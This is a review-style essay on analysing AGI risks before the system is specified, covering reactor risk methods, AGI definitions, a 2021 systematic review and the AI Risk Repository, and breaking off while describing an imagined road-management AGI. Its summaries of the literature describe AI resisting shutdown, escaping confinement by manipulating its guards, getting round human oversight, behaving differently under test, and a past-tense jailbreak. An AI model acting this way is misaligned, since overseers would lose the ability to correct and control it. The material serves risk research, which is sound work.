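# Analysing the risks of artificial general intelligence before the system and its uses are specified

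## What a risk analysis needs to know, and what is missing for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at human level or above. Risk analysis is a structured way of working out what harm a technology could cause, and how likely and how severe that harm would be. Analysts normally start from a specification of the system and a description of its deployment domain. The specification sets out what the system can do, what goals it pursues, and what tasks and powers people give it. The deployment domain is the setting in which the system works, including its users and tasks, the equipment it can reach, and the institutions and safeguards around it.

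For AGI, most of both descriptions is missing. Companies are trying to build such systems, and governments want to know how dangerous they would be, but nobody can say with confidence what the first ones will be able to do, who will run them or what they will control. Formal modelling of the risks is also scarce, according to a 2021 systematic review.

### The three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers fill a table in which each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

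R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths gives the same product as one certain death, but hardly anyone would plan for the two in the same way.

They also separated frequency, which comes from repeated trials, from probability, which they used to mean a degree of confidence. To set the scale, they imagined a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence that someone about to draw a coupon has that its number will be 632 or lower. The same scale applies to any event, including one that can happen only once. On this view, a shortage of data is a reason to use probability, so the lack of any record of AGI accidents does not by itself prevent an analysis. The difficulty comes earlier, when someone has to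 fill in the table's scenario column.

### How a reactor answers them

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes how analysts fill in the table for a nuclear power plant. They name the outcome they want to prevent, damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They look for events that could lead to it, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often a pipe of that size breaks. Then they work out which further failures would have to follow, and multiply the frequency of the break by the probability of those failures.

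In an invented example, the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pump fails one time in 100, and the valve on the only other cooling line sticks one time in 100. Multiplying these figures gives core damage by this route about once in 10 million years. The multiplication is valid only if the pump and valve fail independently, so analysts pay particular attention to single faults that could disable both. Adding the frequencies of all routes to core damage gives the total.

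The analyst can list what can happen because the plant's design specifies which pipes, pumps and valves exist and what each one has to do. The likelihoods come from records of similar components. The consequences depend on the deployment domain, which includes the containment building, the weather and the people who live nearby. The Commission (NRC) divides the work into levels accordingly. A Level 1 analysis estimates how often the core might suffer damage, usually starting from a reactor at full power, and its uncertainties are relatively small because engineers understand the protective systems well. Level 2 covers the release of radioactive material. Level 3 covers health effects and economic losses, and it has the largest uncertainties even when the plant's drawings are complete, because it depends on conditions outside the plant, such as wind direction.

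### What the word "AGI" specifies

There are no design drawings for AGI, and the term itself supplies few of the missing details. The broad definition given at the start is close to the one in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the think tank RAND, instead defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

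*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Drawing on a standard psychological theory of human mental abilities, the paper divides cognition into ten areas, each worth 10 per cent of the score, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Newer models have since replaced them, but the scoring method still makes risk analysis difficult because systems with the same score can have very different abilities. A system that lacks only hearing and a system that lacks only long-term memory storage would both score 90 per cent, although the second could hardly carry out a plan over several months.

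Other definitions are based on learning rather than skill. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises this and most rival definitions, arguing that human cognition is not really general. A system could meet Chollet's standard while knowing little on its first day of use. Its dangerous abilities would then appear only later, while customers were using it.

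Attempts to organise the definitions of AGI have not settled on one. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts them into four families, based on the breadth of tasks, the transfer of learning to new tasks, a list of required capabilities, or some unifying mechanism of intelligence. None is satisfactory in practice on its own. Even "human level" is an imprecise standard, because people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out. "Human level or above" also has no upper limit, so it covers everything from a system on a par with an ordinary office worker to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

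So the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a research team that reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023. Critics and supporters largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei is among those who have suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI, while other commentators deny that anyone will ever build it.

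The choice of definition also changes forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are now dated, but the 69-year gap between them remains relevant because full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

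Even an agreed definition would leave most of the specification blank, because none of these definitions covers what a system will try to achieve, what it is allowed to do or who will give it instructions.

### The system, its domain and the surrounding world

Without knowing a system's capabilities and goals, an analyst cannot list the ways it might cause harm, and any estimate of likelihood is weaker too. Reading the design helps much less than it does for a reactor. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that developers "grow" current models by fitting billions or trillions of internal values to data, so they have no blueprint of a model's internal logic. In January 2025, the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, similarly compared understanding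 such models more closely to understanding growing brains or cells than aeroplanes or power plants.

Goals are no easier to determine. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the mathematical objective used in training often captures only part of what developers intend. For example, a developer who wants an accurate and helpful assistant may train a model to predict the next word of a text.

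A risk analysis also needs a description of the domain, meaning the tasks, the users and the connections to other equipment. One company may have a model draft letters while another lets the same model place orders and change records. A mistake that is easily corrected in a draft may be hard to reverse in an order. When the domain is unknown, there are more scenarios to consider, but estimates of likelihood and severity suffer more, because they depend on how many people use the system, what they ask it to do and what it can access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is to define the domain's boundary even for existing systems. Safety standards require the intended use and foreseeable misuse to be identified. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's capabilities vary with the prompt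 and the tools connected to it. Companies also adapt one another's models and build them into larger products, with no standard way to list the dependencies, so risks can go unnoticed where the parts meet.

The surrounding world contains the safeguards, rivals and institutions that determine whether a failure stops early or spreads. Not knowing what these will be mainly weakens the estimates of likelihood and severity. Kaplan and Garrick loosely expressed risk as hazard divided by safeguards, where a hazard is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a liner is much less risky than crossing it in a rowboat. With AGI, the analyst does not know which safeguards will exist. Bengio and colleagues describe several pressures on them. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Major legislation usually takes years, while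 the best systems improve from month to month. A small number of models also serve healthcare, finance and education at once, so a single fault could cause failures in all of them. Rivalry can also add new scenarios, such as a company rushing a release because a competitor is close behind.

### Unknown numbers, unknown structure and unlisted outcomes

Risk analysts distinguish several kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. The NRC sets them out in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in reactor analyses.

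Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right number to put into a model. An analyst may know that a pump matters but be unsure whether it fails one time in 100 or one time in 1,000, because such failures are rare and data are scarce. Analysts usually replace the single number with a range and carry the range through the calculation. Someone analysing AGI might be unsure whether a monitoring system would catch 90 or 99 per cent of harmful actions.

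Structural uncertainty, which the NRC calls model uncertainty, means not knowing which events belong in the model or how they combine. In the NRC's example, engineers are unsure whether a cooling system needs one pump or two. Suppose there are two pumps and each fails independently one time in 100. If one pump is enough, cooling fails only when both break down, which happens one time in 10,000. If both are necessary, cooling fails when either breaks down, which happens about one time in 50. The estimate changes by a factor of about 200 even though the pumps' failure rates stay the same. A model of AGI could make a similar error by treating human monitoring and an emergency shutdown as separate barriers, when nobody would order a shutdown unless the monitoring had first raised an alarm.

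Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate, as when a plant has no earthquake analysis, and analysts can often show with a pessimistic calculation that the missing piece would not change the result. That method does not work for outcomes nobody has thought of, and for those the NRC relies on other protections such as safety margins. Critics of an early reactor study worried about the scenarios missing from its list. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a row labelled "other" to the list, with its own probability. They argued that analysts always have at least one piece of evidence about that row, namely that nothing in it has happened yet, since it would otherwise already be on the list.

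That evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. An analyst can learn a good deal from decades of running reactors without some unlisted kind of accident, but there is no such record for a system that nobody has yet operated. The "other" row also needs a figure for damage. For AGI, that damage could include existential outcomes, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so even a small probability might outweigh everything else in the table.

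### What had changed by late 2026

Early work on AGI risk had no comparable system to examine. Analysts can now test general-purpose agents, which are AI systems that can carry out many kinds of task with limited human oversight. A test can show that an agent can find a software flaw or work through a long project, and incidents during tests in 2026 have added another kind of evidence.

Testing does not yield a specification, though. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and later techniques, such as giving the model more computing power while it answers, can extend those abilities. Bengio and colleagues write of an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in use. In one experiment they describe, language models adjusted to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs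 or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In other work, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. Models also now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so a reassuring result may hold only under test conditions.

The domain stays open because users choose it. A power company runs a reactor for one purpose, but people give a general-purpose agent whatever work they have, often long after the developer has finished assessing it. Outside analysts face a further difficulty because leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they release. Developers can plan the next model's data and computing power but cannot derive from them a full list of what it will be able to do. Test results from today's model apply to the next one only to the extent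 that the two are similar.

### Should analysts assess a use or a capability?

Some safety engineers hold that risk has no useful meaning until somebody defines the use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues this using the operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars that describes the specific conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in city streets or in snow. General AI models have no such domain, and Khlaaf calls evaluating their risks "intractable" because they have so many possible applications. She proposes a separate assessment for each intended use, covering among other things the field of application, the people involved and how the system connects to its surroundings. Aviation regulators already work this way. They certify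 a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

Khlaaf also doubts that the failure-rate calculations used for reactors transfer to AI at all. Hardware failure rates describe parts that break at random. Software fails because of how people designed it, and in machine learning the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Her criticism applies to any AGI study that assigns a failure rate to an AI component as it would to a mechanical part such as a pump.

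Others think it is valid to analyse general capability in its own right. Schuett argues that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected as developers scale up their models, that models can spread quickly, and that stopping a deployed model from causing harm is difficult. A model that can find and exploit security flaws keeps that ability in every product that contains it, and a list of approved uses does not stop criminals from misusing it. If analysts waited for a defined use, they would start too late. Many developers already assess capabilities directly, using capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a company commits to extra safeguards.

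Capability thresholds do not measure risk, because they leave out who might attack, which targets are exposed and what defences exist. Ziosi and colleagues observe that this makes safeguards harder to justify or calibrate. Touzet and colleagues argue, in Kaplan and Garrick's terms, that capabilities are sources of risk, so a capability score should be an input to a risk model and cannot replace the model's output.

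That seems the right way to divide the work. A capability test helps show what can happen, but analysts cannot estimate how likely or how severe the harm would be without some assumption about the domain. Khlaaf's objection holds on this point. Her remedy fits AGI less well, because people want a general system precisely for uses they have not listed in advance. A developer could still confine such a system to a single domain. The confinement would then be a safety component, like the valve on the cooling line, and someone would have to estimate how often it fails, including when the system itself gets past it.

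## What has been published, and which risks it names

The claim that few people have formally modelled the risks of AGI comes mainly from *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review intended to cover all the peer-reviewed journal articles on the subject. It reports the search terms, the rules for including papers and the number of papers removed at each step. Most of the team work in human factors, the study of how people and technology work together.

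### The 2021 review

On 26 August 2020 the team searched Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery's database. A record had to contain one of five phrases, such as "artificial general intelligence" or "technological singularity", together with a word such as "risk", "safety" or "threat". The search returned 136 records, of which 97 remained after duplicates were removed. The team excluded 80 of those based on their titles and abstracts, read the other 17 in full and kept 11. They then found 18 more candidates in the bibliographies of eligible papers and added five, for a total of 16.

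Eight of the 16 papers were philosophical discussions that used existing theories and concepts to argue about what AGI might do. Five used modelling, ranging from fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, to an economic model of a race between developers. Two assessed existing rules. Bradley (2020) looked at the international standard for risk management, and Nindler (2019) looked at the legal powers of the United Nations. In the last paper, Chen and Lee (2019) surveyed how people viewed AGI in 12 occupations, self-driving vehicles and smart homes.

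Only three papers described what the AGI did. Chen and Lee listed jobs and products, Narain and colleagues (2019) placed it in manufacturing, communication and technology, and Bradley assumed a malicious system. Even these descriptions give little detail. Naming an industry doesn't specify what the system does there, and calling a system malicious describes its intention but not its tasks. The other 13 papers discussed a generic AGI. McLean and colleagues consider this a significant limitation because most formal risk assessment methods need at least some description of tasks and goals, and the most advanced also need a description of the surrounding system.

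None of the papers covered healthcare or defence. Yet a 2017 survey by the risk researcher Seth Baum had found military connections in nine of 45 active AGI projects.

### How much of the scarcity is real?

The total is so small partly because of the review's rules. McLean and colleagues excluded conference papers, books, earlier reviews, arXiv preprints and grey literature (reports that organisations publish themselves). They acknowledge that computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences.

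Other collections indicate how much the rules removed. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), an earlier and less restrictive survey, cited 314 sources. Fewer than a third were peer-reviewed journal articles, and many of those were not directly about AI. The AI Risk Repository, a public database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, draws on 74 documents. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 25 of them are peer-reviewed articles, so a journals-only rule would have removed two thirds of that collection.

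The search terms were narrow too. McLean's team found seven names in the literature for machine intelligence at or above human level but searched for only three of them. They could easily have missed a paper about "high-level machine intelligence", for example. That may be why five of the final 16 papers came from bibliographies rather than databases. Searching for "loss of control" would have a similar weakness, because many of the works cited in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) have titles that mention risks, safety or ethics but not losing control.

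Searches with broader terms return far more papers. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) combined general terms such as "machine learning" with "safe", "robust" and "align". Their November 2023 search produced 2,666 papers from two databases and 117 more from following citations, and they kept 383. Most of these papers have little to do with AGI. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI system would accept correction. The review covered both types of risk and ways to reduce them, so 383 is not a count of risk analyses.

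Sixteen is therefore a poor estimate of the size of the field. The narrower claim that few researchers have modelled the risk formally is better supported. Five of the 16 papers did so, which is almost a third but still a small number, and wider reading does not turn up many more. Sotala and Yampolskiy included books, conference papers and web essays, and still found mainly arguments and proposed remedies. The formal work they mention consists of growth models, which predict how quickly machine intelligence or the economy might expand. These models can provide one input to a risk analysis, but they do not estimate the chance or extent of harm.

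They compared the likelihood of AGI arriving with that of an asteroid impact. If an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation arrives once in 100,000 years, the chance of one in the next century is about 0.1 per cent. They judged that AGI was considerably more likely to arrive in that time, and concluded that the subject deserved study. This comparison is a reasonable argument for doing research, but it is not an estimate of the risk, because it leaves open how often AGI, once built, would lead to catastrophe.

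The shortage remained in 2026. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and on literature that includes preprints and reports. They describe most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing their importance. Several of them develop risk models themselves, so they have an interest in calling for more, but they are also likely to know which models exist.

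### The arguments behind the six categories

McLean and colleagues sorted the risks in the 16 papers they reviewed into six categories and defined each in about a sentence. For the reasoning behind the risks, a reader has to go to the papers themselves and to Sotala and Yampolskiy, who recorded who made each argument.

The risk of "AGI removing itself from the control of human owners/managers" covers both escape from confinement during development and loss of control afterwards. People could lose control gradually as they hand more decisions to AGI systems and come to depend on them, which makes the systems harder to replace even if they stop obeying. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that a system cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off. A system with an ordinary goal would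 thus have a reason to acquire computers and resist shutdown, even if nobody had given it those aims. Yampolskiy (2012) examined how a confined system might get out, for example by manipulating its guards. Armstrong and colleagues (2012) considered an "Oracle AI" that can answer questions but cannot act.

Blay Whitby argued that AGI would have no particular motive to act against people. But the motive Omohundro and Bostrom describe follows from other goals and does not require hostility. Their argument leaves open how strongly a real system would resist shutdown and whether people could still stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the leading versions of the problem and concludes that a clearer account of it may cast doubt on traditional arguments for existential risk.

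"AGIs being given or developing unsafe goals" includes mistakes by the designers and changes that a system makes to its own goals while improving itself. Luke Muehlhauser argued that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable results if a superintelligent machine carried it out. A machine told to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains so that they wanted only what was easy to provide. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single human value could ruin the result. A machine that placed no value on novelty could fill the solar system with minds that repeat one very satisfying experience for ever.

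These examples assume somebody writes the goals down. Developers now train models on data, so the worry has shifted to whether the training objective may differ from what the developers intended.

The title of the third category, "development of unsafe AGI", is misleadingly broad, because its definition is mainly about a race to build the first AGI. If the winner takes most of the reward, each competitor has a reason to skimp on testing. Torres (2019) urged developers not to cut corners on safety to finish first. Naudé and Dimitri (2020) modelled the race as a contest in which everyone pays to compete but only one wins, and suggested that a second prize would help. McLean and colleagues also cite Baum's survey, in which most of the 45 projects had no identifiable engagement with safety. The survey is weak evidence about developers today, since it dates from 2017 and some projects may have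 done safety work that outsiders could not see.

How much a race matters depends partly on how fast the takeoff is. In what Sotala and Yampolskiy call a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, which leaves little time to correct mistakes. A soft takeoff is slow enough for people to stay involved. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that it could be just as bad, because it allows many AGI systems to compete and those least restrained by human values might win.

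"AGIs with poor ethics, morals and values" refers to systems that have no morals, have the wrong ones or cannot reason morally. The argument starts from the loss of human supervision. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the 2010 stock market "flash crash", to which automated trading contributed, as an example of software doing harm before a supervisor can react. When people have less time to step in, they must rely more on the machine to choose well, which is why Boyles (2018) proposed building artificial moral agents. Brundage (2014) was much less hopeful about machine ethics and stressed how hard it is to act intelligently in a complex social setting. The economist James Miller compared the problem to writing laws. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so judges rely on a great deal of unwritten common sense.

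The fifth category, "inadequate management of AGI", concerns institutions. Bradley found that the international risk management standard leaves users exposed to risks they have not anticipated. Nindler concluded that the United Nations needed stronger powers and proposed international oversight, a treaty on AI research and an enforcement agency, with military force as a last resort. This rests on Bostrom's claim that people will have only one chance to manage AGI properly, because rapid advances would soon make the first system obsolete and safeguards designed for it might not work on its successors. The claim depends on very fast improvement. With slower progress, regulators could learn from early failures, as they have with other technologies.

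The last category is existential risk. The central argument is that a powerful system could destroy humanity through indifference, without being hostile. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky wrote, adding that people are made of atoms it could use for something else. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) describes a highly capable system whose goals do not fully match human ones. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and get round it. It might then alter the Earth's environment on a large scale, and humans could die out as a side effect. Sotala and Gloor (2017) considered futures they thought worse than extinction because they would contain so much suffering. The economist Robin Hanson accepted that AGI could make the economy double in months instead of years, but he doubted that this would be a major danger to humanity and compared it to the Industrial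 Revolution.

### Sorting causes from outcomes

The category of existential risk has no mechanism of its own. Arguments for existential risk begin with a system's goals or with people losing control, which the list already covers in other categories. The categories overlap because the list mixes properties of a system, failures of institutions, an event and an outcome.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a hazard as the source of risk, often a model's capability, property or tendency, and defines harm separately. If "hazard" also includes dangerous conditions in companies and governments, the six categories can be arranged in causal order.

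| Place in the causal order | Category in the 2021 review | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard in the system | Unsafe goals; poor ethics, morals and values | A health system has the goal of eradicating cancer and no limits on how to do it |
| Hazard in institutions | Development of unsafe AGI; inadequate management | A company skips tests to beat a rival, and no regulator can intervene |
| Event | Removal from human control | The system blocks attempts to shut it down |
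| Consequence | Existential risk | Humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects |

The cancer example comes from McLean and colleagues, who imagine a system that finds it more efficient to eliminate people with a genetic predisposition to the disease. An analyst could file this under unsafe goals, because the goal was badly stated, or under poor ethics, because no decent agent would use such means. If a company had also rushed the system out under weak regulation, and the system had escaped control and destroyed humanity, the same accident would belong in all six categories. An analyst who entered it six times, each with a probability of one in 1,000, and added up the entries would get six in 1,000. Setting out the events in causal order would instead give a single scenario, with one probability and one measure of damage.

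The arrangement also separates events from their possible consequences. For example, a company might lose control of a system and then regain it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides such incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The first kind needs plans for containment and recovery, but for the second, only work done before the incident is useful.

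An AGI that remained under human control could also cause a catastrophe if people ordered it to. None of the six categories covers deliberate misuse, although McLean and colleagues mention malevolent groups in their introduction. Sotala and Yampolskiy had acknowledged that people might use AGI for weapons or political takeovers, but they concentrated on systems that do harm despite their owners' good intentions. Bengio and colleagues make misuse one of their three main classes of risk, alongside malfunctions and systemic risks. The six categories also have no obvious place for Chen and Lee's subject, the effect of AGI on people's jobs and homes, so anyone using them to look for hazards would have to add both this and misuse.

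### From six categories to 1,725 entries

Much longer lists now exist. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes the first version of the AI Risk Repository, which had 777 entries from 43 documents. By March 2026 the repository had 1,725 entries from 74 documents. All but five of those documents appeared after 2020, and so after McLean's search.

Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. They started with 17,288 records, used machine learning to help screen them, and later added documents that experts recommended. Where the source gave enough detail, they classified each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the result is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. As the sources describe them, 42 per cent of the classified risks are caused by AI systems and 38 per cent by human decisions, while 62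 per cent arise after deployment and 13 per cent before it. The researchers separately sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and AI pursuing its own goals.

Each entry in the total is a category or subcategory of risk taken from one document, so a danger that 30 documents describe can appear 30 times. *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the MIT AI Risk Repository's short web summary of the 2021 review, shows that the review is one of the sources. Some entries turned out not to be risks, and the researchers set aside 87 of them when sorting by cause, including one that read only "governance - regulation". The documents cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains each. Only four of the 74 deal specifically with AGI, and 27 never define the type of AI they mean.

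Users of the Repository must also separate causes from outcomes themselves, because its classification by domain lists hazards such as "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" alongside harms such as "environmental harm". It has no subdomain for existential risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), based on 86 papers, comes closer to the separation a risk model needs. It lists 13 categories of risk separately from 50 sources of risk, but does not assess how plausible any of them is.

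The Repository cannot show whether a longer list of risks means more formal modelling, because Slattery and colleagues included documents that classify risks and excluded those about how to assess them. Their database has no information on likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks. It therefore provides material for the scenario column of Kaplan and Garrick's table but none for the other two. Even the scenario column needs more work, since an entry such as "competitive dynamics" names a condition without describing how it leads to harm.

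A long list can even make modelling harder. Jackson and colleagues use the Repository to illustrate the breadth of AI risks, and say that current methods cannot handle the number of variables and interactions involved. The 24 subdomains alone form 276 pairs, any of which might interact, so an analyst has to choose which to model. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a study in which members of the Repository team consulted 272 experts about priorities. Such a study can help the analyst choose, but the analyst still has to build the causal model.

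Formal work has grown since 2021, but the evidence for this is outside the Repository. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) apply structured hazard analysis to loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces causal pathways to catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and parts of the loss-of-control problem. Misuse is easier to model than AGI risk in general because the analyst can at least name an attacker and a target.

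### Newer reviews

No later systematic review appears to have repeated the 2021 study. Slattery and colleagues' 2026 list of earlier systematic reviews of AI risks includes only one on AGI. *Global Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) covers similar topics but is a conceptual review. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) discusses healthcare, one of the gaps that McLean's team noticed, but it is a discussion paper and not a formal model.

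The closest successor to McLean's review is Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's review of existential risk from AI in *AI going rogue?* (2026). They searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and kept 81 of 233 records. That is five times McLean's total, but the search terms differed, so the increase does not measure growth in AGI research.

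Bareis and colleagues found that AGI was still poorly defined and that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions on which its development would depend, such as chips, investment, ownership and regulation. This supports McLean and colleagues' 2021 complaint about missing specifications, and the agreement is more convincing because the two teams began from such different positions. McLean and colleagues assumed that AGI would be built, while Bareis and colleagues openly criticise research on existential AI risk, which they think draws attention away from present harms.

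Bareis and colleagues report that calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates are "very widespread" in the papers they reviewed. This is compatible with the shortage of formal work, because an author can state a probability without building a model. One paper in their collection put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 per cent, and others cited a survey in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061. Such figures do not show which events would lead to harm or how those events combine. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make speculation look objective. This criticism is fair when a figure stands alone, but weaker against a model that states its assumptions, because a reader can change one and see how the result changes. Their review does not separate the two cases.

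A more inclusive review is under way. Existential Risk Observatory is working with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute on *Solving the Right Problem*, a project to collect threat models, which the organisers define as accounts of the causal pathways by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They began with academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish. They also accept book chapters and blog posts, so much of the literature that McLean's rules excluded would qualify. In 2026 they were still gathering documents and had not reported any findings.

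## Writing a specification for a system that does not exist

Analysts who want to apply a formal method of risk analysis to AGI have to supply the missing description of its tasks and goals. They can do this in several ways, and their choice affects which hazards they can find and how far the findings will apply to the system somebody eventually builds.

### Generic systems, levels and present models

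An analyst can assess the risks of AGI without specifying a particular system. On the website Keep The Future Human, readers judge a list of risks from "super-capable, highly autonomous, and very general AI" by answering three questions about each. Would such AI enable the harm in a way or on a scale that would not otherwise exist? Would anyone benefit from causing it? Would existing institutions effectively prevent it? A reader who answers yes, yes and no has found a serious problem.

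These questions apply to any AGI, whoever builds it, but the answers depend on details the reader has to imagine. One person may picture a bank's AGI under strict supervision, while another pictures a copy running on a criminal's computer. They will answer the last question differently and may not notice why. A generic system also has no specified parts or connections, so an analyst cannot say where a safeguard should go.

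An analyst can also describe a system by its level of capability and autonomy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on actions and carry them out independently. An analyst might specify a system that can do a month of skilled office work but needs a person's approval before it spends money, then remove the approval step and see what changes. The results would apply to any system at that level, but the description leaves out who uses the system and what it is connected to.

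Analysts can also start from an existing model. Reid and colleagues confine their analysis to agents built from large language models, which plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat. They can therefore describe real components, such as the software that turns a model's output into actions. They do not claim their framework covers other kinds of AI, and they warn that some methods of oversight depend on properties of current models that may not last.

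Extrapolating from a present model can also mislead an analyst about how a future system will be used. Reid and colleagues reproduce measurements by the evaluation organisation METR of the longest tasks that agents can complete with 80 per cent success, and an analyst could extend that trend to a future system. But most of the tasks come from software engineering, which Reid and colleagues consider an exception because a program can check the output and mistakes show up quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to check the work. The extended trend would therefore predict one ability of the future system, but not what jobs people will give it.

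### Restricting the permitted uses

A developer or regulator can instead limit what an AGI may do until an ordinary assessment becomes possible. Drone operators already work this way. The worked example in *A prospective method to support Unmanned Aircraft Systems operators* is a flight to remove ice from wind turbine blades in Soria, Spain. The drone has a take-off mass of 58 kg, is 2.8 metres at its widest and flies at less than 35 metres a second, over land with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre. These facts put the danger to people on the ground in class 4 of a standard table, and a parachute lowers it to class 3. The flight also stays below 150 metres in uncontrolled airspace over countryside, and its overall rating is low risk.

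The inputs describe the aircraft, the place and the safeguard, but not how the drone's software makes decisions. If an AGI flew the same drone and could do nothing else, a crash would do much the same damage, so part of the assessment would still apply. The analyst would still need evidence about how often the AGI would crash. The condition that it could do nothing else is also hard to meet. An AGI that could send messages to the operator might persuade the operator to approve a flight over a village, and the population figure would then be wrong.

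Such limits are easiest to enforce when one organisation controls everything the system deals with. Reid and colleagues sort deployments of agents by how much governance the agents share. An insurer that runs every agent in its own claims department can change or stop any of them. If its agents join a marketplace with other companies' agents, the insurer depends on shared rules. On the open internet there may be no common authority. The insurer can still restrict its own agent there, but not other parties' agents that send it messages.

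Evidence that a system is safe at de-icing turbines is little evidence that it would be safe in a hospital. Restriction is therefore useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow one deployment, but much less useful to someone who wants to know what could happen once an AGI has wide powers.

### MILTON, an imagined road manager

Analysts can invent a detailed future system and setting, known as an envisioned world. Designers of human spaceflight operations have used the same technique because they too have to plan for work that nobody has done yet. *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021) uses the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothetical AGI, Prometheus. McLean and colleagues found in a 2021 review that few studies described what an AGI did, and several of these researchers then began to write their own descriptions.

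In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined MILTON, an AGI that manages road transport in one Australian state in about 2050. The name is short for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. The government owns MILTON, and a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it. It controls autonomous vehicles, road infrastructure, electronic signs and surveillance systems, though some people still drive conventional cars. It communicates with the public through apps, radio, news outlets and social media.

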